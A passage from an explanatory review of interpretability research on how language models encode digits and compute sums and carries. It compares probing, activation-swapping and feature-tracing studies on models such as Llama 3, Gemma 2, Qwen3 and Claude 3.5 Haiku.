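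This explanation fits all three bases, but three is a small sample. It is also hard to reconcile with the derivation from wrapping around, which applies to base 16 as well and would favor periods of 2, 4, 8 and 16. It doesn't extend easily to three-digit tokens either, because the coprime factors of 1,000 are 8 and 125, not 2 and 5. If the base-16 model had learned to add less well, its lack of structure might not need a special explanation. A better test would be to train models in bases 6, 12 and 14, which have coprime factors, and in bases 8 and 9, which don't.

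### Resistance to noise

Levy and Geva also suggest that storing digits separately protects a number from small errors. Suppose a model stores 120 as a single magnitude and an operation introduces an error of 1%. The stored value becomes 121.2, and the model writes 121. If the model stores 1, 2 and 0 separately, an error of 1% is too small to change any of them. On a digit circle, moving a point by 1% of the radius changes its angle by less than 0.6°, while a misreading requires a change of more than 18°. The model could then return each digit to its proper position and continue without the error.

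The argument is sound as a comparison between digits and a single magnitude, but it does not explain base 10, because digits in base 8 or 12 would give similar protection. It also gives no reason to prefer digits over waves in the whole value, since several waves together tolerate errors almost as large.

A model also doesn't seem to need readable digits to do exact arithmetic. In the three-digit experiment of Fu and colleagues, one of the AdamW models learned to solve sums outside its training set, yet probes could not read the units digit from its embeddings. Its later layers may still have computed digits, so this is evidence only against a strong version of the argument.

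Štefánik and colleagues applied their sine probes to the separate parts of each layer in Llama 3.2 1B and found that the attention output largely lost the wave pattern and the following MLP largely rebuilt it. This could mean that the model can restore a disturbed number, but the MLP may just be copying the number from the earlier hidden state, which is also part of its input and still has the pattern intact. Štefánik and colleagues credit the pattern's stability mainly to the residual connections.

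Even a perfect digit code would protect a digit only after the model has selected it, and it would protect a wrong digit just as well as a right one. To explain errors in Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity with random noise and then rounds it down. If the lower columns come to 0.98 of a carry, an error of 0.03 can push the estimate past 1, and the model then writes a digit that is one too high.

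## Whether models compute with separate digits

A probe can read information that the model never uses. For example, in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), probes could read the carry from the hidden state, but swapping activations in 64 pairs of sums never produced the complete answer that a changed carry should give. To test whether models add with separate digits, researchers have edited single digits inside a model and swapped the neurons that respond to one digit place.

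### Reversing one digit in the hidden state

Levy and Geva used prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which Llama 3 8B normally completes by repeating the number. They edited the hidden state at the number's token in layer 3, where their probes could already read the digits but the number had not yet reached the final "=". For one place at a time, they did the following:

1. Take the part of the hidden state that lies in the plane of that place's digit circle.
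2. Subtract it, which removes the original digit.
3. Add it back in the opposite direction, 19 times as strong.

Reversing both directions of the plane moves the point half a turn. The 7 in 375 goes from 252° to 72°, the position of 2, so the model should answer 325. Levy and Geva amplified the new digit in case other representations of the same number in the model would outweigh it. They amplified it by the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number.

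They ran the edit on every number from 0 to 999. In the table, an answer is close if it is within one step of the intended number, where a step is 10 if the tens digit was edited, for example. (Their wording excludes answers a full step away, but then only exact answers would count as close for the units digit.) The last column gives the share of random numbers that would be close.

| Edited place | Exact | Close | Close by chance |
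|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | 19% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Units | 15% | 50% | 0.3% |

A random number would be an exact match 0.1% of the time. Levy and Geva also tried editing along the magnitude direction of Zhu and colleagues, adjusted to aim at an exact number, and succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The digit circles therefore influence the answer much more precisely than the magnitude direction. The units result is the most impressive because half of the answers came within 1 of the target, whereas after a hundreds edit, an answer could be off by 100 and still count as close.

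Even so, the edit missed its exact target at least 85% of the time. Levy and Geva suggest that other representations of the number may have survived the edit, or that the model had already passed on some information before layer 3. The factor of 19 may also cause errors, because replacing a component with its reverse at 19 times the strength shifts the hidden state by 20 times the component's original size. If a direction that the model uses for the hundreds overlapped with the tens plane by 5%, the edit would disturb the hundreds by as much as the size of the original tens component.

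The edit also can't distinguish a digit circle from a wave in the whole value, because half a turn has the same effect on both. The experiment doesn't test addition either, because when one number is 0, the model only has to copy the other.

### Neuron groups for the units, tens and hundreds

Baeumel and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that respond to the digits in one place during addition, then swapped only those neurons' activations between two sums.

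To find the neurons, they generated 1,000 sums of three-digit numbers with three-digit answers and no carries. For the units, they sorted the sums by their pair of units digits, so 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all belong to the class 7 + 1. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score, which compares how much its activation varies between classes with how much it varies within them:

Fisher score = sum of *n*<sub>c</sub>(μ<sub>c</sub> − μ)² / sum of *n*<sub>c</sub>σ<sub>c</sub>²

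Here *n*<sub>c</sub> is the number of sums in class *c*, μ<sub>c</sub> and σ<sub>c</sub>² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation in that class, and μ is its mean activation over all the sums. Neurons that score above a threshold form the units group. Baeumel and colleagues built the tens and hundreds groups in the same way and tried thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0.

With this many sums, a neuron insensitive to the units digits would score only about 0.06 by chance, so even the lowest threshold selects neurons that are sensitive to them. But a score of 0.6, the best threshold for the units in Llama 3 8B, means that the pair of digits explains only 37.5% of the variation in a neuron's activation, so the neuron may also respond to other things. At the best thresholds, the groups together contained 60.3% of the MLP neurons in each relevant layer of Llama 3 8B, or more than 8,000 neurons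 per layer. Few neurons belonged to more than one group, and the overlap was below 2% at thresholds of 0.7 and above.

In the paper's example, replacing the units group's activations with those from a sum whose answer is 773 changed the answer to 347 + 231 from 578 to 573. But both original answers have a 7 in the tens place, so this pair can't be used to tell whether the swap left the tens digit unchanged. The 200 pairs in each main test avoid this problem because the two sums share one number and differ in every digit of the other, as in 123 + 456 = 579 and 123 + 562 = 685. Swapping the units group should then give 575, swapping the tens group 589, and swapping the hundreds group 679.

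The next table shows how often the model's answer changed to exactly the intended hybrid when the second number differed. Results were similar when the first number differed.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
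| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

All three models have multi-digit tokens and write the answer as one token, so the tokenizer does not separate the digits. Without the swap, a model would almost never produce a hybrid such as 589. In Llama 3 8B, for example, swapping the hundreds group raised the average probability of the intended hybrid from 0.23% to 45.79%. Baeumel and colleagues report each group's results at its best threshold, which somewhat inflates the rates, but this can't explain an effect this large.

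Baeumel and colleagues also measured the probability of all eight answers that combine digits from the base and the source. Any probability that the original answer lost and these combinations did not gain must have gone to other answers. The table shows the changes for addition in percentage points, with this remainder in the last column.

| Model | Swapped group | Original answer | Intended hybrid | Other combinations | Other answers |
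|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Units | −78.9 | +30.9 | +18.2 | +29.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Tens | −57.3 | +22.8 | +8.4 | +26.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Hundreds | −77.0 | +45.6 | +6.7 | +24.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Units | −36.9 | +23.2 | +6.4 | +7.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | Tens | −28.7 | +17.7 | +3.4 | +7.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | Hundreds | −41.4 | +29.7 | +2.4 | +9.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Units | −86.2 | +27.8 | +23.7 | +34.7 |
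| OLMo 2 7B | Tens | −83.2 | +42.6 | +11.2 | +29.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Hundreds | −77.8 | +37.4 | +6.3 | +34.1 |

In the two smaller models, a quarter to a third of the probability moved to answers with at least one digit from neither sum. This should not happen if each group computed only its own digit. The units group of Llama 3 8B also affected the tens, since 10.6 of its 18.2 points for other combinations went to answers with both the tens and units digits of the source. In the 70B model, swaps caused fewer stray answers, but the model usually still gave the original answer. Either much of the larger model's calculation happens outside the groups, or other neurons compensate for the change.

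The groups are therefore partly separate, since each one affects the digit in its own place more than the other two. Group size alone does not easily explain this, because a large, indiscriminate swap would push all three digits toward the source's digits.

### Subtraction and single-digit tokens

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 8B relies on largely distinct neurons to add and subtract digits. Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, the addition and subtraction groups overlapped by 19% for the units, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. The overlap for the hundreds reached 45% in layer 20. These overlaps are still far above chance, since two random sets of 100 neurons from a layer of about 14,000 would share less than one neuron on average.

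The pattern was different in Gemma 2 9B, which writes the answer one digit at a time, starting with the hundreds. From layer 28, when both numbers had reached the last position, the hundreds group made up 70–90% of each layer. The tens group was large only from layer 28 to layer 31, and no neuron qualified for the units group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma needs the tens only to check for a carry.

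Swapping Gemma's hundreds group raised the probability of the source's digit by about 87 to 92 percentage points. The researchers call this result somewhat trivial because the swap replaces most of the layer. Gemma processes one digit place differently from the others, but the order in which it has to write the digits could explain this.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines many of the same neurons but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that many neurons each apply a simple rule, or heuristic, and slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit it. On this account, models neither follow a general procedure for addition nor memorize the answers.

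Their main example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens for numbers in that range. Suppose other neurons favor even results, results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and results with a 5 in the tens place. Within the range, only 158, 168 and 178 are even and leave a remainder of 3, and only 158 also has a 5 in the tens place. No single neuron has to compute the answer, and the conditions can apply in any order.

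Nikankin and colleagues studied the four basic arithmetic operations in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, using problems with single-token numbers. In Llama 3 8B, they ranked neurons by how much swapping each one's activation affected the answer. They could replace the activations of all but about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer with averages and still preserve most of the correct answer's score.

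They then compared each neuron's strongest inputs with a list of possible rules. A neuron matched a rule if the overlap between the inputs that activated it and the inputs that the rule covers exceeded 0.6. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons matched at least one rule. Two knockout experiments tested whether the rules matter:

- Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Problems that did not fit it suffered less.
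- Switching off the neurons whose rules fit a particular problem did much more damage than switching off equally many neurons with unrelated rules.

The first drop is partial because several rules support each answer and some neurons fail to respond to problems that fit their rule. These failures also help explain errors. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but the neurons' combined push toward the right answer was slightly smaller.

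These neurons accumulate gradually across Pythia's saved training checkpoints. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced. However, they caution that they defined the rules themselves and that models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

### Heuristics as fragments of digit processing

Baeumel and colleagues reply that many of these heuristics may be parts of a digit-by-digit calculation. For example, a neuron that responds to results with a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 is responding to a units digit of 4 or 9, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 is responding to a hundreds digit of 9. They examined the 20 highest-scoring neurons of each digit group in layers 15 to 24 of Llama 3 8B and found the expected matches. For instance, a neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was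 in the hundreds group.

They describe this as a small exploratory analysis. It is also biased toward their view, because it selects the neurons with the highest Fisher scores, which are the ones that depend most on a single digit position. Other neurons may not fit as well. For example, the range from 150 to 180 in Nikankin and colleagues' main example depends on the hundreds and tens digits together.

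A later paper, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), gives the reply some independent support. It applied the same classification to important addition neurons in Llama 3 8B. The most common label was a digit pattern in the result (808 neurons), followed by a remainder of the result (596) and a range for the result (387). One neuron can have several labels. Digit patterns depend on digits by definition, and remainders after division by 2, 5 or 10 depend only on the units digit. But ranges are common too, and a range corresponds to a single digit place only if its limits fall on the right multiples of 10 or 100.

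The two views differ less about individual neurons than about how the neurons are organized. If a model had only an unstructured bag of rules, we would not expect swapping the units group to leave the other digits unchanged. If it had three independent digit calculators, the swap should succeed almost every time and produce no stray digits. The results for Llama 3 8B lie in between. One could compare the views directly by counting how many of the 200 most important neurons in each layer affect several digit places.

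### The same neurons in symbols, text and code

Naganna and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models use the same neurons when a calculation is written in another format. They gave the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems to three base models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B). They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. The proportion of shared neurons was greatest among roughly the top 50 to 100 in each layer, so the most important neurons are also the least tied to a format.

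Disabling the shared neurons quickly damaged the calculation in every format, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons alone were nearly sufficient in the later layers, as long as attention and the earlier layers stayed intact.

The researchers then looked for problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors and 80–85% of multiplication errors, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that these failures come from different activity in shared neurons, not from separate mechanisms for each format. But the model had already computed the right answer in the successful run, so the copied activations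 may have carried that answer over. The test shows that later layers can use these activations in another format, but it does not show that the shared neurons computed the answer digit by digit.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) extends the question to 13 models. It relates whether a model solves a given problem in another format to the activity of components that matter for numeric sums, and checks this relationship by swapping activations.

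The rules were less stable across formats than the neurons. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B had exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Some neurons may have several roles, or the classification may be too sensitive to small changes in activation.

### When the digits of the answer appear

If a model adds column by column, the digits and carries should appear in a sensible order as it calculates. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) looked for such an order in Llama 3 8B Instruct by training linear probes on the last token's hidden state in each of the 32 layers. Yan also converted each hidden state directly into token scores to find the layer where the correct answer first scored highest.

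| Information | When it becomes readable |
|---|---|
| Form of the sum (*a* + *b*, *b* + *a* or *a* + *a*) | Near 100% by layer 14 |
| Whether the units, tens or hundreds produce a carry | Rises from layer 14, near 100% by layer 19 |
| Exact sum, within a group such as 500 to 509 | Rises sharply at layer 16, near 100% by layer 19 |
| Each digit of the answer | High and stable after layer 28 |
| Correct answer token ranked first | First happens between layers 23 and 31 |

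Yan concludes that the model first recognizes the problem, then computes, then separates the result into digits, and finally prepares the output. This order would mean that the model doesn't use separate digits to compute the sum.

The evidence for this part of the sequence is weak. All the sums from 500 to 509 have the same hundreds and tens digits, so a probe for the exact sum only had to distinguish ten units digits, which it could do by layer 19. The probes for separate digits may have done worse because Yan trained them on fewer examples, about 800 compared with 3,200 for each group of sums. Yan also notes that the probes show only what information can be read from the model, not whether the model uses it.

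Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, followed up by directly editing hidden states in the base version of Llama 3 8B. Replacing the last token's hidden state with one from another sum never made the model give that sum's answer at layer 16 or earlier, but always did from layer 17 on. Switching off attention from layer 18 on had almost no effect, so the remaining layers can finish the answer at the last position alone.

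The edits in these late layers changed one digit of the answer at a time. To turn 423 into 453, Yan subtracted the direction for a tens digit of 2 and added the direction for a tens digit of 5. Yan found each direction by comparing the average hidden state for answers that had that digit to the average for answers that didn't.

The edits worked when Yan had learned the directions from answers with the same hundreds digit. Directions learned from answers with a different hundreds digit mostly failed, but they worked after a suitable rotation. Random rotations did not help. A tens digit of 5 therefore has a different direction in 453 than in 753, although the ten digit directions are arranged in nearly the same way relative to each other.

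This result supports separate digits in one sense, because each digit of the answer can change without the others. But it rules out a stricter version in which one fixed plane holds all the information about the tens digit regardless of the hundreds digit. The dependence on the hundreds digit grew in later layers, perhaps because the hidden state there has to select one token out of a thousand. The planes Levy and Geva found for numbers outside a calculation could be more independent.

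### A rough sum and an exact units digit

Anthropic's account of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku involves only one exact digit. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, replaced the model's MLP neurons with a larger set of features, which are artificial neurons that usually have a clearer meaning. They then traced how the features influence one another. For 36 + 59, they found two paths:

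- A rough path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and produces a sum near 92.
- A units path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and produces a sum ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The model needs no separate tens column or explicit carry, because the rough sum already includes the extra ten. The method works as long as the rough sum is within 5 of the true answer.

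The units path works like a memorized addition table, and the model also uses it outside ordinary sums. One feature for 6 + 9 was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the model could add 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

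When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described adding the units and carrying the 1, but the features behind its answer were the same as before. A model's description of its method is therefore not reliable evidence of how it adds.

This account comes from a few traced examples. The features only approximate the original model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The two paths also don't extend easily to longer numbers. For a three-digit answer, the rough path would still have to be accurate to within 5, or the model would need an exact path for the tens digit too.

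### Adding on several circles at once

Feucht and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that add on circles. At layer 18, they identified 28 MLP neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, which fall into clusters by period. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a companion article from the company where several of them work, explains the calculation with 6 + 8:

- Period 5: 1 + 3 = 4
- Period 10: 6 + 8 = 14, which has the same position as 4

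Together with the other circles, these positions represent 14. A number's position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 depends only on its units digit, while its position on those with longer periods also depends on higher digits.

To test whether the model uses the circles, Feucht and colleagues moved them all to the positions for a new sum. When asked which month comes four months after March, the model computes 3 + 4 = 7. Moving the circles to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Across their tasks, the edits generally shifted answers toward the intended targets. But they had to make the circles ten times as strong as usual, which they take as a sign that these features may not fully control the later layers.

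They also swapped a larger part of the hidden state from questions about months into ordinary sums. In more than 60% of cases, the model then gave either the internal sum, such as 14 for six months after August, or that sum plus exactly 100. An answer of 114 shows that the hundreds can come from one sum and the last two digits from another. Separate digits would allow this, but so would waves whose periods divide 100.

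The same ambiguity applies to the neuron groups of Baeumel and colleagues. A neuron that followed a wave of period 100 in the answer would easily qualify for their tens group, because such a wave closely follows the tens digit. Their swaps could still distinguish the possibilities if the original and new units digits are far apart. For example, if the base answer is 579 and the swap changes the units digit to 1, a model with separate digits should answer 571, while a model that combines the new units digit with a rough sum or a long wave should answer 581, which is closer to 579.

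The result of one of their tests, in which the source sum had a carry, fits separate digits better. When the base answer was 578 and the new units digit was 2, answers of the form 572 gained more probability than answers of the form 582, even though 582 is closer to 578.

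## How carries are handled in addition

A language model writes the highest digit of a sum first, but that digit can depend on the lowest digits of the numbers being added. For example, 347 + 652 = 999, but 347 + 653 = 1000. A model with single-digit tokens therefore has to choose between 9 and 1 before it writes the rest of the answer.

Long chains of carries are rare. When two numbers are added, a column produces a carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, and doesn't if they add up to 8 or less. If they add up to 9, it produces a carry only when it receives one from the right. Two random digits add up to 9 in 10 of 100 cases, so the column immediately to the right is enough to determine an incoming carry 90% of the time, and the two columns to the right are enough 99% of the time. A model could therefore get most carries right without following a chain to its end.

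### Swaps that introduce a carry

Baeumel and colleagues also tested whether their neuron groups for the units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B hold information about carries. They started from a sum without carries, such as 347 + 231 = 578, and replaced one group's activations with those from a sum with a carry. Each test used 200 pairs of sums.

| Swapped group | Source sum | Answer if only the digit changes | Answer if the carry comes with it |
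|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 347 + 415 = 762 | 572 | 582 |
| Tens | 347 + 482 = 829 | 528 | 628 |

In both tests, the answer without the carry gained the most probability, and the answer with the carry gained much less. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms probably determine the carries.

The result is evidence against a simple mechanism in which the units neurons compute 7 + 5 = 12, keep the 2 and pass the 1 to the tens neurons. The swap covered several layers, so tens neurons in the later layers could have responded to the new units activations, but they mostly did not.

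This result does not show where the model computes the carry. The tens neurons might compute it from the operands' units digits, so that swapping the units neurons would not affect it. Other neurons might respond only to carries. The selection method could not have found these because it used sums without carries, where their activations would never change. Baeumel and colleagues also note that they examined only MLP neurons, not attention.

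The carries are at least present in the layers where the swapped groups lie. Those are layers 15 to 24, and Yan could decode the carries with probes by layer 19 in the instruction-tuned version of the model.

In Gemma 2 9B, a similar swap does transfer a carry. The longer version of *The Lookahead Limitation*, a 2025 paper by Tanja Baeumel, Josef van Genabith and Simon Ostermann, reports the test. Gemma first writes only the hundreds digit, which is 5 for 347 + 231 = 578. The researchers overwrote the tens group in layers 28 to 31 with activations from 347 + 482 = 829. On average over 200 such swaps, the original hundreds digit lost 49.6 percentage points of probability, and the digit one higher gained 48.8. In this example, the higher digit is 6, although neither 578 nor 829 starts with 6. It is the sum of the original hundreds digits, 3 + 2, plus the carry from the second problem's tens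 digits, 4 + 8.

The difference between the models may come from how they tokenize numbers. When Gemma writes the hundreds digit, it needs only the carry from the tens column, whereas Llama has to produce the tens digit at the same time. The abstract of *The Lookahead Limitation* as published in November 2025 no longer mentions this experiment, which is a reason for some caution.

### Looking one column ahead

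The main proposal of *The Lookahead Limitation* is that models estimate each carry from the next column alone. Let *t* be that column's sum and *m* the largest carry that could reach it from farther right. The carry it sends to the left must then be one of these values, or lie between them:

*t*/10 rounded down, and (*t* + *m*)/10 rounded down

If the two values are equal, the carry is that value. If they differ, under the rule, the model is assumed to pick one of them at random. When two numbers are added, *m* is 1.

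In 147 + 293 = 440, the tens column adds up to 13, or 14 with the carry from the ones column. Both 13/10 and 14/10 round down to 1, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1 and the hundreds digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit could be 3 or 4, depending on whether the units column produces a carry. Here, 7 + 5 = 12 carries a 1 to the tens, which raises their sum to 10 and carries a 1 to the hundreds. When the tens digits add up to 9, a model that used only the tens column to work out the carry would get the hundreds digit wrong about half the time.

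The researchers tested this with five sets of 100 sums. The table shows how often each model got the hundreds digit right.

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
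| **Tens add up to 9, carry from the units** | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| **Tens add up to 9, no carry** | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 75% | 80% | 100% |

The three models with single-digit tokens made nearly all of their errors on sums where the tens digits add up to 9, as the rule predicts. Llama 3 8B, which writes the whole answer as one token, was accurate on both kinds of sum.

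A wrong hundreds digit also affected the digits after it. When a model began the answer to 246 + 155 with 3, it tended to write 391 rather than 301. When it began the answer to 256 + 142 with 4, it tended to write 400. The researchers suggest that the models choose the later digits to keep the answer close to the correct one.

The errors are in the right places, but there are too few of them for the strict version of the rule. A model that ignored the units column could not distinguish the last two types of sum. If it carried in 70% of them, it would get 70% of one type right and 30% of the other. Whatever the share, the two accuracies would add up to at most 100%. The measured accuracies add up to 143% for Gemma 2 2B, 148% for Mistral and 174% for Gemma 2 9B, so all three models must use some information about the units.

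Linear probes trained on 4,500 sums appear to contradict this. Just before Mistral and Gemma wrote the hundreds digit, the probes decoded the tens digit less accurately than the hundreds digit, and the units digit with less than 24% accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence that the models do not use the units digit when they write the hundreds digit.

To get the hundreds digit right, the only information a model needs about the units is whether they produce a carry. If a hidden state encoded only that about the units, the best guess for the units digit would be 0 if there was a carry and 9 if there was none, and it would be right only 19% of the time. The low accuracy on the units digit is therefore compatible with a hidden state that encodes the carry perfectly. A probe trained on the carry itself would be a better test.

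### More numbers and longer numbers

When a model adds more numbers, larger carries can come from the right, so the digits in the next column alone determine the carry less often. With four numbers, the largest possible incoming carry, *m*, is 3, and the carry is uncertain whenever the column sum ends in 7, 8 or 9.

*The Lookahead Limitation* predicts the accuracy for the first digit by counting how many of the possible column sums leave the carry uncertain. This treats all the sums as equally likely, although two random digits add up to 9 ten times as often as they add up to 0. With random digits, the next column leaves the carry uncertain in 10% of cases for two numbers, 20% for three, 30% for four, and so on. The table gives both predictions, along with the results from the paper's first version for prompts without a solved example.

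| Numbers added | Published prediction | Prediction for random digits | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% |

Both models decline roughly as predicted at first, then faster. The researchers suspect that the models saw few sums of many numbers in training.

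The paper calls the prediction an upper bound, but it is one only for a model that chooses at random between possible carries. Some carries are much more likely than others. With three numbers, a model that looked one column ahead and always chose the more likely carry would get about 97% of first digits right, rather than the predicted 90%. A model can therefore exceed the prediction without looking further ahead, and accuracy below the prediction doesn't prove that it follows the one-column rule.

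Llama 3 has a similar weakness where one token ends and the next begins. It splits the numbers in 111382 + 111634 = 223016 into groups of three digits and writes 223 before 016. The last digit of 223, the thousands digit, depends on a carry that starts in the tens (8 + 3 = 11) and passes through the hundreds, which add up to 9. On such sums, Llama 3 70B got the thousands digit right only 48% of the time, compared with 67% when the carry came directly from the hundreds and 79% when there was no carry. The 8B model also showed a sharp drop. Carries are only part of the difficulty, because the 70B model got the digit in each place wrong 21% to 30% of the time even when there were no carries.

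### The carry as a gradual quantity

In the lookahead account, the next column either settles the carry or leaves the model to guess. Wen and colleagues (ICML 2026) propose instead that a model estimates how close the lower columns come to producing the next carry.

They gave Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, where each carry can be 0, 1 or 2. They stopped each answer at the first wrong digit, so all the answer digits before each recorded hidden state were correct. Most of their analysis concerns the final layer and the fifth digit of the answer, for which they chose the sums so that the three carry values were equally common.

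The carry potential is the value of all the lower columns, measured in units of the current one. If *r*<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the next column to the right, *r*<sub>2</sub> the sum of the one after that, and so on, the potential is

Φ = *r*<sub>1</sub>/10 + *r*<sub>2</sub>/100 + *r*<sub>3</sub>/1000 + …

Rounding Φ down gives the carry. In their example, 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the calculation for the hundreds digit goes as follows:

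1. The units add up to 3 + 2 + 6 = 11 and the tens to 2 + 9 + 3 = 14.
2. The potential is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51.
3. The carry is 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

The potential also equals the sum of the numbers formed by each number's last two digits, divided by 100. Here, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, so the potential is 1.51.

Their linear probes read the potential and the other quantities from the final layer with these accuracies:

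| Quantity | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model is about to write | 98.81% |
| Last digit of the column sum | 98.60% |
| Incoming carry | 96.84% |
| Correct digit | 94.85% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.08% |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.41% |

The last figure compares with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues attribute it to the lack of a clear boundary between right and wrong answers. If errors are near misses, the hidden states of wrong answers should lie close to those of answers that were only just right.

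They examined this with UMAP, which draws points with many dimensions on a flat map while trying to keep close neighbors together. Within the ten clusters for the output digits, the states form strands that run from one cluster to the next. The states on a strand have column sums that are equal or differ by a multiple of 10. When the column sum is 1, for example, the strand runs from digit 1 (carry 0) through digit 2 (carry 1) to digit 3 (carry 2). The potential rises smoothly along the strand, and most of the errors lie in the gaps between clusters.

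UMAP can distort distances and create gaps that are not in the data, so Wen and colleagues also measured distances in the original 2,560 dimensions. They measured from a state in the middle of each strand, and the distance generally grew as the potential rose above or fell below that state's potential.

The exceptions were the strands for column sums ending in 8 and 9, where a carry would turn a 9 into a 0. In the final layer, the clusters for 9 and 0 are far apart, so the digits lie along an open curve rather than on a circle like the one Levy and Geva describe. This may not be true of earlier layers.

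The model computes the digit well before its final layer. Wen and colleagues trained probes on every layer and found that the column sum and the correct digit were almost unreadable through layer 23, then abruptly became readable at layer 24. The model's own output step, applied to the hidden states, could extract the digit only from about layer 30 onward.

Separate probes for the carry were also trained on the outputs of attention and of the MLPs. Accuracy rose in sharp steps on the attention outputs, and accuracy on the MLP outputs mostly followed. This suggests that attention brings much of the carry information to the position where the model writes the digit. Swapping only MLP neurons would miss that part of the process, though Qwen3 and Llama 3 may handle it differently.

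### Errors near whole numbers

Wen and colleagues turn the potential into a prediction about errors. They assume that the noise in the model's estimate of Φ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. An error occurs when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number before the model rounds it down. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of an error is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

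where Q(*z*) is the chance that a value on the standard bell curve exceeds *z*. The first term covers carries that come out one too low and the second covers carries that come out one too high.

They fitted the formula to Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors and got σ ≈ 0.05. Take two sums in which the correct carry is 0:

- At Φ = 0.95, the distance to 1 is 0.05, or one standard deviation. The chance of an error is Q(1), about 16%.
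- At Φ = 0.80, the distance to 1 is 0.20, or four standard deviations. The chance of an error is Q(4), about 0.003%, or one in 30,000.

The actual error rates rose steeply near whole numbers and were lowest about halfway between them. The fitted curve explained 80% of the variation. The first and last digits of the answer followed the pattern less closely than the digits in between, which is unsurprising for the last digit because no carry reaches it.

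The curve predicts where errors fall better than it predicts how many there are. If potentials are spread fairly evenly, noise of 0.05 should make about 4% of digits wrong, but Qwen3-4B got 13.7% wrong on a test set of the same kind of sums. Other sources of error may account for some of the difference, or the noise may vary from sum to sum.

The noise increased to 0.12 when the model added four numbers and to 0.25 when it added five. At 0.25, the risk of error is about 5% even when the potential is halfway between two whole numbers. The formula also fitted Gemma 3 4B on ten-digit numbers (σ ≈ 0.07) and Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers (σ ≈ 0.05), with R² around 0.7.

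The carry potential has a counterpart in a wave code for the whole number. Suppose that a model added 123, 392 and 136 on a wave of period 1,000, where each hundred takes up 36°. The total angle would be 36° × 6.51, where 6.51 is the hundreds column sum of 5 plus the potential of 1.51. The model would have to round 6.51 down to get the digit 6. Noise of 0.05 would correspond to 1.8° on this wave. A model that adds waves and then converts the result into digits should therefore make errors when this kind of total is near a whole number. But a model with separate digit circles could produce the same errors if it estimated the carry from a rough sum of the lower columns.

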